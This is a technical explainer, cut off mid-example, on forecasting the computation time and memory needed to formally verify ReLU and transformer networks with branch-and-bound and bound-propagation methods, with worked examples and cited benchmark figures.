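# Forecasting the cost of formally verifying a neural network

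## What a neural network verifier does and where its running time goes

Formally verifying a neural network means proving that it behaves in a stated way for every input in some region, not just for the inputs that were tested. The programs that attempt these proofs, called neural network verifiers, can be very slow, and their running time is hard to predict. For example, ACAS Xu, a widely used test set, is based on 45 networks that issue turn advisories to keep aircraft from colliding. All 45 have the same shape, with 300 neurons in six layers. Yet *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some instances never finished.

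Anyone planning to verify a network would like to know beforehand how long it will take. How well they can predict this depends on what the verifier does as it runs.

### The question and the possible answers

A ReLU network is a stack of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant to get z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is off when z is negative, and outputs zero. It is on when z is positive, and outputs z unchanged. Its output is linear in z in each mode, so if the mode of every neuron is fixed, the whole network becomes one affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that checking a property is then easy. The difficulty comes from neurons that are on for some inputs in the region and off for others.

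A property is a statement about the network's outputs that must hold for every input in a given region. The most common one is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x₀, such as a photograph, if every x within a chosen radius ε, meaning ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, gets the same class as x₀. Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single input number, so for an image ε = 2/255 lets each pixel value move up or down by up to two of 255 steps, independently of the others. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) puts this and many other properties into one form. It adds final layers that reduce the network's output to a single number y, and the property holds exactly when y > 0 throughout the region. For robustness, y is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes.

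An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, also called the cutoff. The verifier may prove the property, refute it by producing a counterexample (an input in the region that violates the property), or reach the cutoff without deciding, which is called a timeout.

In practice, verifiers also crash or return "unknown", and these cases should be recorded separately. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that, with a 900-second limit, more than half of the inconclusive verdicts came close to the limit, but almost a third came in the first few seconds because many tools rejected the instance. An early "unknown" caused by rejection is not evidence that the instance is hard.

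A verifier is sound if it reports a proof only when the property holds. Even if the algorithm is mathematically sound, the software can be unsound because computers round their arithmetic. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built instances whose correct answers were known by construction. When they set ε to 0.999 times the exact radius at which the network first fails, several verifiers returned false counterexamples. They also found a bug that had caused a popular verifier to report false proofs, and worked with its developers to correct it. In the 900-second runs, nearly all the wrong verdicts arrived within a few seconds, so a very fast answer may mean that the instance is easy or that the verifier is wrong.

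### Attacks, bounds and splitting

Many verifiers begin with an attack, which searches the region for an input that makes y as small as possible, usually by following the network's gradients. If the attack finds an input with y below zero, the property is false and the verifier can stop. A failed attack does not prove the property, because the search may have missed a violating input. Troxell and colleagues note that attacks often expose false properties quickly. The harder cases are properties that are true but difficult to prove.

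In bound propagation, the verifier uses the limits on the input to compute a guaranteed lower limit l and upper limit u for each neuron's z, layer by layer. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three cases. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on across the whole region, and if u ≤ 0, it is off. In both cases the neuron is linear, so the verifier loses no precision. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to replace the ReLU with straight lines above and below it. These lines are valid bounds but loose, and looseness in one layer carries into the next. The last layer gives a lower bound on the true minimum of y. If that bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, either the property fails or the bounds were too loose, and the result does not show which.

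An incomplete verifier stops there. Its proofs are valid, but it may end without an answer. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time and memory, usually through branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron, splits the instance into two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and bounds each. A subproblem with a positive lower bound is finished, and any other is split again on another neuron. This process must end, because only affine functions remain once every unstable neuron is fixed on or off. But the problem is NP-hard and the number of subproblems can grow exponentially, so practical tools enforce a time limit or sometimes a cap on the number of subproblems, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) explains.

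### Two neurons, worked through

Let the input be a single number x between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(2 − x) − 1.5.

The property to prove is y > 0.

The first neuron receives x, which can be negative or positive, so it is unstable. The second receives 2 − x, which lies between 1 and 3, so it is always on. Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, bounds each neuron separately. ReLU(x) is at least 0 and ReLU(2 − x) is at least 1, which gives y ≥ 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and does not prove the property. The bound is loose because the two minimums occur at different inputs, x ≤ 0 for the first neuron and x = 1 for the second.

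The verifier now splits the first neuron at zero. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0, so y = 0.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so y = x + (2 − x) − 1.5 = 0.5. Both halves satisfy y ≥ 0.5, so the property is proved after three bounding steps, one for the whole region and one for each half.

That cancellation happens only if the verifier keeps x as a symbol. With plain intervals, the right half still gives −0.5, and the verifier would have to keep splitting the input. On a piece of width w inside [0, 1], the interval bound is 0.5 − w. Pieces of width one half give 0, which is not quite enough, and pieces of width one quarter give 0.25. The proof takes nine bounding steps in total, counting the pieces that were later split.

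A better bound can prove the property without splitting. Wang and colleagues describe a method that bounds an unstable ReLU(x) from below by a line αx, where the verifier may choose any slope α from 0 to 1. Here that gives y ≥ αx + (2 − x) − 1.5, and the smallest value of the right-hand side on [−1, 1] is α − 0.5, at x = 1. A slope of 0 gives the same −0.5 as before, which is too low to prove the property. Any slope above 0.5 proves it, and a slope of 1 gives the true minimum, 0.5. The same instance therefore takes one, three or nine bounding steps depending on the method, though finding a good slope also takes some computation.

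An attack on this instance would waste time because no violating input exists. If the constant were −2.5 instead of −1.5, an attack that tried x = 0.5 would get y = −0.5, which is a counterexample, and the verifier would stop before computing any bounds.

### Where the time goes

For a whole set of instances, the bill breaks down like this:

total time = the sum, over all instances, of start-up + attack + (number of subproblems × average time per subproblem)

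The cutoff limits how much each instance can add to the total running time. Bounding the undivided region at the start counts as one subproblem. Some verifiers bound many subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU). For these, the average time per subproblem is the batch's running time divided by the number of subproblems in it.

The user chooses the number of instances. Start-up time is easy to measure by running the tool on a trivially small network, as the competition's organisers did. Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools with start-up times from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds; the winner, α,β-CROWN, took 5.6 seconds. If a user checks 10,000 images and restarts α,β-CROWN for each one, start-up alone takes more than 15 hours. The user can cap attack time by limiting the number of attempts, but nobody can be sure beforehand whether the attack will succeed.

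Time per subproblem is nearly as easy to estimate. It depends largely on the size of the network and the bounding method, and a few trial steps give a rough measurement. Bunel and colleagues computed their bounds with linear programs, optimisation problems in which every constraint is linear. Solving one took 0.17 seconds on a network with 1,226 ReLU neurons and more than 2 seconds on a similar network with 4,804. Within their one-hour limit, they could therefore solve about 21,000 programs on the smaller network and fewer than 1,800 on the larger.

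The number of subproblems is the hard part to forecast. It depends on how loose the first bounds are, how close the property comes to failing, and the order of the splits. *Learning to Split* includes a toy network in which splitting one neuron first closes off a branch immediately, while starting with the other neuron leaves more splitting to do. The number of subproblems also tends to be the main factor in running time. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) remark in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* that total bounding time is "often well approximated by the number of considered subproblems".

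That rule of thumb works within one method and breaks down between methods, because tighter bounds cost more per subproblem and leave fewer subproblems to bound. On a subset of the ACAS properties, the best method of Bunel and colleagues spent 1.81 seconds on each subproblem, against 0.30 seconds for an older verifier called Reluplex. On the full set it nonetheless solved 98.4% of the properties within one hour, where Reluplex managed 79.3% in two. (Part of the gap may come from the software underneath, since Reluplex used a potentially slower solver for its linear programs.)

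Actual running times vary accordingly. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran α,β-CROWN with a cutoff of 600 seconds per instance. On one network for recognising handwritten digits, 929 instances took 1.5 GPU hours. On a network for small colour photographs, 500 instances took 51.7 GPU hours. The verifier left 307 of those 500 unsolved, and at 600 seconds each, these runs took 51.2 hours, nearly all of the total.

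### What a timeout leaves unknown

If a run is stopped at a cutoff of 600 seconds, the instance needs more than 600 seconds, but how much more is unknown. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) reports that most earlier work on forecasting running times treated stopped runs as if they had finished at the cutoff. According to *Run2Survive* (2020), this systematically underestimates the true times.

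Suppose four instances take 2, 3, 5 and 40 seconds and a fifth times out at 600. Recording the timeout as 600 gives a mean of 130 seconds, but if that instance would really have taken six hours, the true mean is 4,330. Dropping the timeout is even worse, giving a mean of 12.5. The median is 5 seconds whether the last run takes ten minutes or six hours, so it is a safer summary as long as fewer than half of the runs time out, but it is useless for calculating total running time.

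*SATzilla* (2011), a paper on a system that chooses among solvers for logic problems, describes a better way to handle censored times. The method first fits a forecasting model using the cutoff in place of each censored time. It then uses the model to estimate how long each stopped run would have taken, given that it lasted beyond the cutoff, and refits the model with those estimates in place of the cutoffs. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. The estimates still depend on the model's assumptions about times that nobody observed.

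Counting a timeout as 600 seconds is right for a campaign with the same cutoff on the same machine, because the run will take that long. It becomes a problem when somebody wants to raise the cutoff. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 tasks that α,β-CROWN attempted with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds, of which 2,994 timed out. Those timeouts alone took about 832 hours, and their recorded times don't show how many would have finished within 2,000 seconds.

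Timeouts also distort comparisons between methods. Ferrari and colleagues devised a splitting rule that cut the number of subproblems by a factor of 10 to 100 on most properties of one network, but the average running time fell by only 12% because both versions had timeouts, which dominated the average.

### Four kinds of forecast

Forecasts of verification time differ mainly in the information behind them, and better information costs more computing.

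| Forecast based on | Information used | In the two-neuron example |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture alone | Layers, neurons per layer, input size | Two neurons, so at most four on-off combinations |
| One cheap bounding pass | Unstable neurons, first lower bound on y | One unstable neuron; bound of −0.5 |
| A pilot sample of full runs | Times and timeouts on a sample of the instances | Times for the same network on other input regions |
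| The progress of a run under way | Subproblems opened and finished, current lower bound | One half proved, the other still open |

The network's architecture is known before training. It predicts the time per subproblem reasonably well but the number of subproblems poorly. For ACAS Xu, a forecast based only on architecture would be the same for every query, although verification times ranged from seconds to days.

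A bounding pass uses the trained weights and the particular input region, so its results can differ between two instances on the same network. Kaulen and colleagues call such measurements static features, since they stay fixed once the search starts. They include the prediction margin, the gap between the two highest class scores on the unperturbed input, which takes only one ordinary run of the network to compute. Troxell and colleagues propose a similar set of measurements that are quick to compute, including the share of unstable neurons and the looseness of the interval bound, and relate them to timeouts in five verifiers.

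A pilot sample uses the actual verifier and machine, so its running times reflect the settings, the hardware and the mix of easy and hard instances. This makes it suitable for forecasting the total running time of a campaign. It is much less useful for predicting which instances will be slow, and a run that times out gives only a lower bound on that instance's running time.

Once a run has started, a forecast can use what Kaulen and colleagues call dynamic features, such as the number of subproblems so far, the fraction already proved and the time the last batch took. Their system checks these every ten seconds and stops a run when a timeout looks nearly certain. This forecast comes too late to set the original budget, but it can still save most of the time a 600-second run would take.

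## The cost of one bounding pass: depth, width and memory

A network's layer sizes largely determine the time per subproblem, because bound propagation consists almost entirely of multiplications, which can be counted before training. The count varies greatly between methods. On a network with seven layers of 250 neurons, simple interval propagation takes fewer than half a million multiplications, while a popular method that gives tighter bounds takes several hundred times as many.

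The counts below assume a fully connected network with n inputs and L layers of n neurons each, and they cover one side of each bound. Computing both lower and upper limits doubles the counts for interval and backward methods but leaves their ratios unchanged.

### Intervals

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron computes z = 2a − 3b, where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. Because b has a negative weight, the lowest possible z combines the lower limit of a with the upper limit of b, which gives 2·0 − 3·1 = −3. The highest is 2·1 − 3·0 = 2. Each limit uses every weight once, so a layer with n² weights takes n² multiplications per limit, and the ReLU step adds only one comparison per neuron. Over L layers, that makes Ln² multiplications per limit, or 437,500 for L = 7 and n = 250, the same number as running the network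 once on an ordinary input.

These limits take little compute but are loose, as the two-neuron example showed. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the gap between the lower and upper limits can grow exponentially with depth.

### Back-substitution with CROWN

CROWN works backwards, which lets it keep track of how neurons depend on the same inputs. To find a lower limit for a neuron, it writes the neuron's z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces each ReLU in that sum with a line. For an unstable neuron with limits l and u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l) and the lower line is λz, with a slope λ between 0 and 1. CROWN uses the lower line for outputs with positive weights and the upper line for those with negative weights. This leaves a weighted sum of the previous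 layer's z values, each of which is a weighted sum of outputs one layer further back. CROWN repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain, then computes the lowest possible value from the input limits.

Taking one neuron back through one layer means multiplying a row of n coefficients by an n × n weight matrix, which costs n² multiplications. For all n neurons in a layer, the cost is n³. But the lines depend on l and u for every earlier neuron, so CROWN has to bound the layers in order, and each layer needs its own trip back to the input. Layer 1 needs no substitution, layer 2 goes back through one layer, layer 3 through two, and so on:

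(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (L − 1)) n³ = L(L − 1)n³/2 ≈ L²n³/2

With L = 7 and n = 250, this comes to about 383 million. Dividing by Ln² gives a ratio of Ln/2, which is 875. The exact sum, without rounding L − 1 up to L, is 328 million, for a ratio of 750. Doubling the width multiplies the computation for back-substitution by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four. The factors for intervals are four and two.

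The verifier can skip any neuron that intervals already show to be stable, because its ReLU is exactly linear and a tighter limit would change nothing. If that is true of 80% of the neurons in every layer, the number of multiplications falls by about 80%. A hybrid method that needs less computation uses intervals for all the hidden neurons and goes backwards only once, from the output. It takes about 2Ln², or 875,000, multiplications, but the lines are looser.

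The amount of computation also grows with the number of output constraints. Robustness for a ten-class classifier involves nine constraints, one per rival class, and each adds a row, and so Ln² multiplications, to the last backward trip. Nine rows take 3.9 million multiplications here, only 1% of the total. At about 875 rows, the last trip takes as many multiplications as bounding all the hidden neurons, so a classifier with 1,000 classes would need about twice as many in total as one with ten.

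### Optimising the slopes

α-CROWN, the bounding method inside the α,β-CROWN verifier, treats the slopes λ as adjustable and improves them by gradient ascent. Each step repeats a bounding pass and computes its gradient, which costs a small multiple of the pass itself.

The amount of computation depends more on what each step recomputes than on the number of steps. If the verifier takes 20 steps for one output constraint and holds the hidden neurons' limits fixed, the repeated passes add 20Ln², or 8.75 million, multiplications, about 2% of the original back-substitution. If every step also recomputes the limits of all hidden neurons, the total is 7.7 billion multiplications.

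| Method | Multiplications, before gradients | L = 7, n = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Ln² | 0.44 million |
| Intervals, then one backward trip from the output | 2Ln² | 0.88 million |
| CROWN for every neuron | L²n³/2 | 383 million |
| CROWN, then 20 α-CROWN steps for one output constraint | L²n³/2 + 20Ln² | 392 million |
| 20 α-CROWN steps that recompute every neuron's limits | 10L²n³ | 7.7 billion |

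### Does a constant number of passes cover it?

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose a simpler rule. One pass over a network with M weights takes about M operations, and they assume that a standard incomplete verifier makes a constant number K of passes, so the running time is O(KM). They give no timings to support this model.

It fits intervals, where K is 1 for each side, and the hybrid, where K is 1 plus the number of output constraints. It does not fit CROWN when CROWN bounds every neuron, because K is then about Ln/2, which grows with both depth and width and is 875 for the example network. α-CROWN multiplies whichever K applies by the number of steps.

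The problem begins with the second hidden layer, so it does not appear in the paper's worked example, which has only one. That network has 50 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, or 12,000 weights in all. Intervals give the exact range of every hidden neuron, so nothing needs back-substitution and the rule holds. Gokavarapu and colleagues also state a weaker version of the rule, in which the cost is polynomial in the layer widths and linear in the number of passes. That version holds if the number of passes is allowed to grow with the network.

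Zonotopes are another case where K grows. A zonotope is a set described by a centre and a list of directions, called generators, each scaled by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) propagate zonotopes through a network using only matrix operations, which suits GPUs. A linear layer multiplies the centre and every generator by the weight matrix, so q generators take about qn² multiplications. Each unstable neuron then adds a generator to cover its approximation error. If the input starts with n generators and every neuron adds another, the total for both lower and upper bounds is L(L + 1)n³/2, or 438 million for the example network. With only 25 unstable neurons per layer, the total is 142 million.

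Verifiers can cap this growth by merging generators, but *RAZeR* (2026) notes that each reduction loosens the enclosure. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested capped zonotopes on recurrent networks. These networks read a text word by word, so distance in the text acts like depth. The paper predicted that one zonotope bound at a distance of 1,024 would take at least ten times as much work as an interval bound. The zonotope bounds still loosened with distance. On the GRU, a common type of recurrent network, the largest perturbation that the zonotope could certify at a distance of 1,024 was, in the median, between 2 and 36 millionths of the one at a distance of 1. On the LSTM, another type, it was between 1% and 12%.

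### Linear programs and semidefinite programs

CROWN uses one lower line for each unstable neuron. A linear program uses both output ≥ 0 and output ≥ z, together with the same upper line, and a solver finds the lowest network output that satisfies all the constraints. Every linear program has a dual problem, and any feasible solution to the dual gives a valid bound. Gokavarapu and colleagues explain that bound propagation can be seen as a quick way to build such a solution. With the same limits on the hidden neurons, the linear program is therefore at least as tight.

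Solving a linear program has no fixed operation count, because the number of solver iterations varies. In the timings of Bunel and colleagues, a network with nearly four times as many ReLUs took more than eleven times as long per program. Tightening the bounds on every hidden neuron takes two programs per neuron. At 0.17 seconds per program, this would take up to seven minutes for their smaller network, which has 1,226 ReLUs, before the first split.

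Semidefinite relaxations need even more computation and memory. They also constrain the products of pairs of neuron values, which captures relations that a neuron-by-neuron relaxation ignores. This requires a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron and input. The example network has 1,750 neurons and 250 inputs, so the matrix has about four million entries, while a linear program needs only a few thousand variables. A solver that factorises the full matrix needs on the order of 2,000³, or eight billion, operations per iteration, about 20 times as many as the whole CROWN calculation. Semidefinite relaxations can be worthwhile on a small network, but they are poorly suited to branch and bound, which may repeat the calculation thousands of times.

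### Convolutions and GPU batches

A convolutional layer needs many more multiplications than it has weights, because it applies the same weights at many positions. A layer with 32 input channels, 32 output channels and 3 × 3 filters on a 16 × 16 grid has 9,216 weights, but interval bounding uses each one at 256 positions, which makes 2.4 million multiplications. A fully connected layer between the same 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs would need 67 million. For this layer, a forecast based on stored weights is therefore 256 times too low, and one based on layer widths is 28 times too high.

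Back-substitution also takes less computation at first. A neuron depends on a 3 × 3 patch one layer back and a 5 × 5 patch two layers back, so most of its coefficients are zero. The patches widen until they cover the grid. There are still 8,192 neurons to bound, and the coefficients linking two such layers then take 268 megabytes for each side.

Multiplications do not convert into seconds at a fixed rate either. GPUs are much faster at multiplying large matrices than at many small operations, so a method with 875 times the multiplications usually takes far less than 875 times as long. Moving data can also take longer than the arithmetic. *Faith* (2022) found that transformer verifiers were using GPU routines written for ordinary transformers, which read the same numbers from the GPU's main memory more than once. Combining the routines halved the reads for a matrix. It is safer to time a few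 passes on the actual machine and use the formulas only to extrapolate to similar networks.

Bounding subproblems in batches also uses the GPU's parallelism, until its arithmetic units are fully occupied or its memory is full. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran ten rounds of branch and bound on a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons. Raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 increased the number of subproblems handled from 6,236 to 49,888, and peak memory from 212 to 1,537 megabytes. Each extra place in the batch added about 0.37 megabytes, so one of their 48-gigabyte cards could hold roughly 130,000 subproblems of this size at once.

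### Memory as a separate limit

A pass that needs too much memory fails, unless the user shrinks the batch or chooses a looser method. A budget should therefore include forecasts of both memory and time. The size of the weights is a poor predictor of peak memory. In the digit classifier, the weights take about 1.5 megabytes, less than 0.1% of the peak at the larger batch size. Nearly all the rest is taken up by the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN, which need one number for every combination of layer, output constraint, subproblem and neuron. The seven-layer example, with nine constraints and a batch of 4,096, has 64.5 million slopes, which take 258 megabytes, compared with 1.75 megabytes for the weights.

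Plain CROWN has no adjustable slopes, but it has to hold the coefficient matrices from back-substitution in memory. For d layers of width h, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak as (d + C)h² numbers, where C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once. In their measurements, doubling the width of a four-layer network from 4,096 to 8,192 neurons per layer raised the peak from 3.8 to 14.8 gigabytes, close to the predicted factor of four. Memory grew faster with depth than predicted. Going from four layers to eight at width 4,096 should at most double the peak, but it rose to 16.7 gigabytes, more than four times as much. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point to extra buffers that the software allocates as it builds its internal model of the network. A pilot run should therefore test memory at the full depth.

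### Spreading one pass over two GPUs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to the library underlying α,β-CROWN. One of them, tensor parallelism, splits the weight and coefficient matrices across GPUs, and each GPU computes only with its own slice. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone take about 4 gigabytes, splitting the matrices across two GPUs cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes.

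The saving came with looser bounds in deeper networks. Exact limits for the hidden neurons would require constant communication between the GPUs, so the implementation uses intervals for many neurons instead. The bounds matched the single-GPU result almost exactly on a network labelled 256×2. They were off by 2.5 to 5.6 on two 256×4 networks, and by as much as 792 on a 256×6 network. The bounds were still valid, but one that loose is very unlikely to prove anything about class scores.

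The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. The GPUs assemble each layer's full weight matrix just before that layer's calculation and discard it straight afterwards. Every GPU still performs the whole calculation, so the bounds were identical to the last bit, and there is no reason to expect a speed-up. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. In branch and bound, it didn't fall at all on the digit classifier, because the technique divides the weights but not the slopes. On an image classifier with 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of slopes, the peak rose slightly, from 4,611 to 4,642 megabytes per GPU.

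An early version of the experiment compared runs with different batch settings, and therefore different workloads, so its apparent 27-fold advantage for sharding is not reliable. All the experiments used only two GPUs, so it is unknown how well either technique works on larger clusters.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks of the same size. An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, but self-attention computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the input. Interval arithmetic ignores how the factors in these products are related. If both factors equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1. For 128 tokens and vectors of width 768, the scores in one layer also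 involve 12.6 million products, and each needs its own relaxation. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, developed adjustable linear bounds for these products, similar to α-CROWN's adjustable slopes.

The scores then go through softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, observe that existing verifiers lose precision by relaxing softmax without regard to how the network uses the result. They prove that if each score has its own interval, the worst case puts every score at one end of its interval. With 128 scores, that leaves 2¹²⁸ combinations, but at most 129 need to be checked. Raising a score increases the weighted average of the values only if that score's value is above the current average, so in the worst case, scores with values above some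 threshold go to one end of their intervals and the rest go to the other. The answer is exact for the given intervals, though the intervals may be loose.

Memory use grows quickly even on tiny models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran a two-block vision transformer whose roughly 75,000 parameters take up 0.3 megabytes. Ten rounds of branch and bound covered only 78 subproblems but needed just over a gigabyte.

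Work on much larger models gives up part of the guarantee. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 12 blocks. The certified property is that the predicted next token stays the same under small changes to the embedded input (the numbers that represent the text). The method uses zonotopes to enclose the network's derivatives over this range of inputs, but only for a selected group of tokens, because computing derivatives for all 50,257 was intractable.

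The method's certificates rely on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54% of samples at a radius of 0.002, but some certificates were unsound. With a multiplier of 2.0, 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no unsound certificates, but the certified share fell to 40%. Choosing the multiplier from test results is sensible engineering, but it doesn't prove that the certificates are sound, whereas α,β-CROWN's bounds are proven.

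Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept sound bounds but verified single layers of GPT-2 instead of the whole model. They compared these layers with the simpler networks that researchers train to make them interpretable, and proved that the two outputs never differ by more than δ in any coordinate, for all inputs in a set. Finding the smallest provable δ requires a binary search, so each result takes several verifier runs. For one such network at layer 1, they proved a δ below 1, which is about as large as the changes that adversarial inputs cause in the model itself. The provable δ was larger at later layers. Attacks also found larger actual differences there, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining the simpler network at layer 6 with verification in mind cut the provable δ by about 90%.

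They built each layer's input set from sampled activations, because the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". The results therefore don't guarantee anything about the whole path from input text to output. To get such a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately and checking that its output set fits inside the next block's input set. Splitting L layers into B equal blocks would also cut the back-substitution work from about L²n³/2 to L²n³/(2B), because back-substitution would stop at the start of each block. But the verifier would have to enclose the values in a plain box at every boundary, which discards the relations between neurons, as intervals do. The boxes also don't fit together yet. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the input set Ladner and Althoff could handle was about five times too small.

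## Whether one pass settles the property: margins, bounds and Lipschitz estimates

One bounding pass takes a fairly predictable amount of computation, and some instances need no more than that. Let y* be the smallest value of y in the region. An attack gives an upper limit U on y*, and bound propagation gives a lower limit B. The run ends without splitting if U is negative, which refutes the property, or if B is positive, which proves it. If B is negative and U is positive, the verifier has to split, and the instance may take a lot of computation.

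Many of these in-between instances can still be solved quickly. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on two competition benchmarks whose organisers had kept only instances that neither an attack nor an incomplete verifier could settle. With a cutoff of 600 seconds, it solved 251 of 500 instances on one and 421 of 500 on the other. If each timeout accounts for 600 seconds of the total running time, the solved instances took an average of about 5 seconds on the first benchmark and 13 on the second. This may be partly because α,β-CROWN computes tighter bounds than the organisers' incomplete verifier did.

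### Four measurements of an instance

U can be either the prediction margin, which is y at the unperturbed input, or the attack margin, which is y at the worst input the attack found. The attack margin is usually lower and so a tighter limit. B can be either the first lower bound or the improved bound after the verifier has optimised its slopes. In the two-neuron example, with x = 0 as the unperturbed input, both margins are 0.5, the first bound is −0.5 and the improved bound is 0.5.

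The changes between these numbers are as informative as the numbers themselves. If the margin falls from 4.0 to 3.8 under attack, either y barely reacts to the perturbation or the attack is weak. If it falls to 0.1, the property is close to failing. Suppose optimisation lifts the lower bound from −3 to −0.2 on one instance and from −3 to −2.7 on another. Splitting then has to gain 0.2 on the first and 2.7 on the second, so the second will probably need many more subproblems.

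Raw values are comparable only within one network. Multiplying the weights and constants of the last layer by ten multiplies all four measurements by ten and makes the instance no harder. Dividing the improved bound by the prediction margin removes this effect. (In the timeout predictors that Kaulen and colleagues trained, the bounds mattered mainly in the early stages of a run.)

### How the relaxation error grows

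The difference between B and y* is the relaxation error, which accumulates across the unstable neurons. For a neuron with limits l and u, the upper line lies furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u + |l|).

A neuron with a wider range can have a smaller gap. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, compare a neuron with limits −2 and 18 to one with limits −4 and 4. The largest gap is 1.8 for the first and 2.0 for the second, although the first range is more than twice as wide. The proof depends on the gap at the point where the relaxed network violates the property. In their example, that point has z = 8 for the wide neuron and z = 0 for the narrow one, so the gaps there are 1.0 and 2.0.

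A larger ε makes more neurons unstable and widens the gap at each one. Take a first-layer neuron with z = 1 at the unperturbed input. Its limits are 1 − r and 1 + r, where r is ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Up to r = 1 the neuron is stable and adds no error. Beyond that, the largest gap is (r² − 1)/(2r), which is 0.75 at r = 2 and 1.875 at r = 4. In experiments on small colour photographs and synthetic data, *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) found that the number of unstable neurons rose with larger perturbations and with smaller margins, and described this number as a good indicator of looseness.

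The number of unstable neurons doesn't show how much each one affects the output. For a network with one hidden layer, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) proves that the total error is at most a sum with one term per neuron, each scaled by that neuron's output weight. A hundred unstable neurons with tiny output weights can therefore add less error than one with a large weight.

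Depth also adds error, which is easiest to calculate for intervals. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define tightness as the width of the exact output range divided by the width of the interval range. They study networks without ReLUs, where the exact range is easy to compute. With random weights, the contributions that pass through n hidden neurons have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows like √n. Interval propagation adds their absolute values, and that sum grows like n. At width 100, with normally distributed weights, tightness is about one eighth for one hidden layer, and each further hidden layer multiplies it by roughly another eighth. They prove that in untrained networks, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. CROWN avoids this loss because it is exact on networks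 without ReLUs.

The theory gives no such simple rule for bounds that use lines. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) analyses networks of width d in which every weight equals 1/dᵖ, so each layer multiplies the error by d¹⁻ᵖ. With d = 100, the error shrinks tenfold per layer if p = 1.5 and grows tenfold if p = 0.5. But the scores change by the same factor, so the error relative to the margin does not change with depth in this construction. The example shows little more than that depth alone does not determine the absolute error.

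In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of ε on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table gives shares of the test images. The last column is for an exact integer-programming solver limited to one hour per image.

| ε | Misclassified or refuted by attack | Proved by fast bounds | Undecided | Undecided by the exact solver |
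|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 65% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.03 | 20% | 24% | 55% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 1% | 46% | 41% |

As ε grows, the undecided share rises and then falls, because at large ε the attack succeeds on more images. The exact solver becomes steadily less effective, cutting the undecided share by 87% at ε = 0.02, by about half at 0.03 and by only 12% at 0.05. A budget therefore needs more than a count of the instances that one pass leaves open, since the same share can require very different amounts of work.

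### What single-neuron relaxations cannot prove

Optimising the bounds further helps only up to a point. Suppose a network computes the larger of two inputs, a and b, both between 0 and 1, as

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

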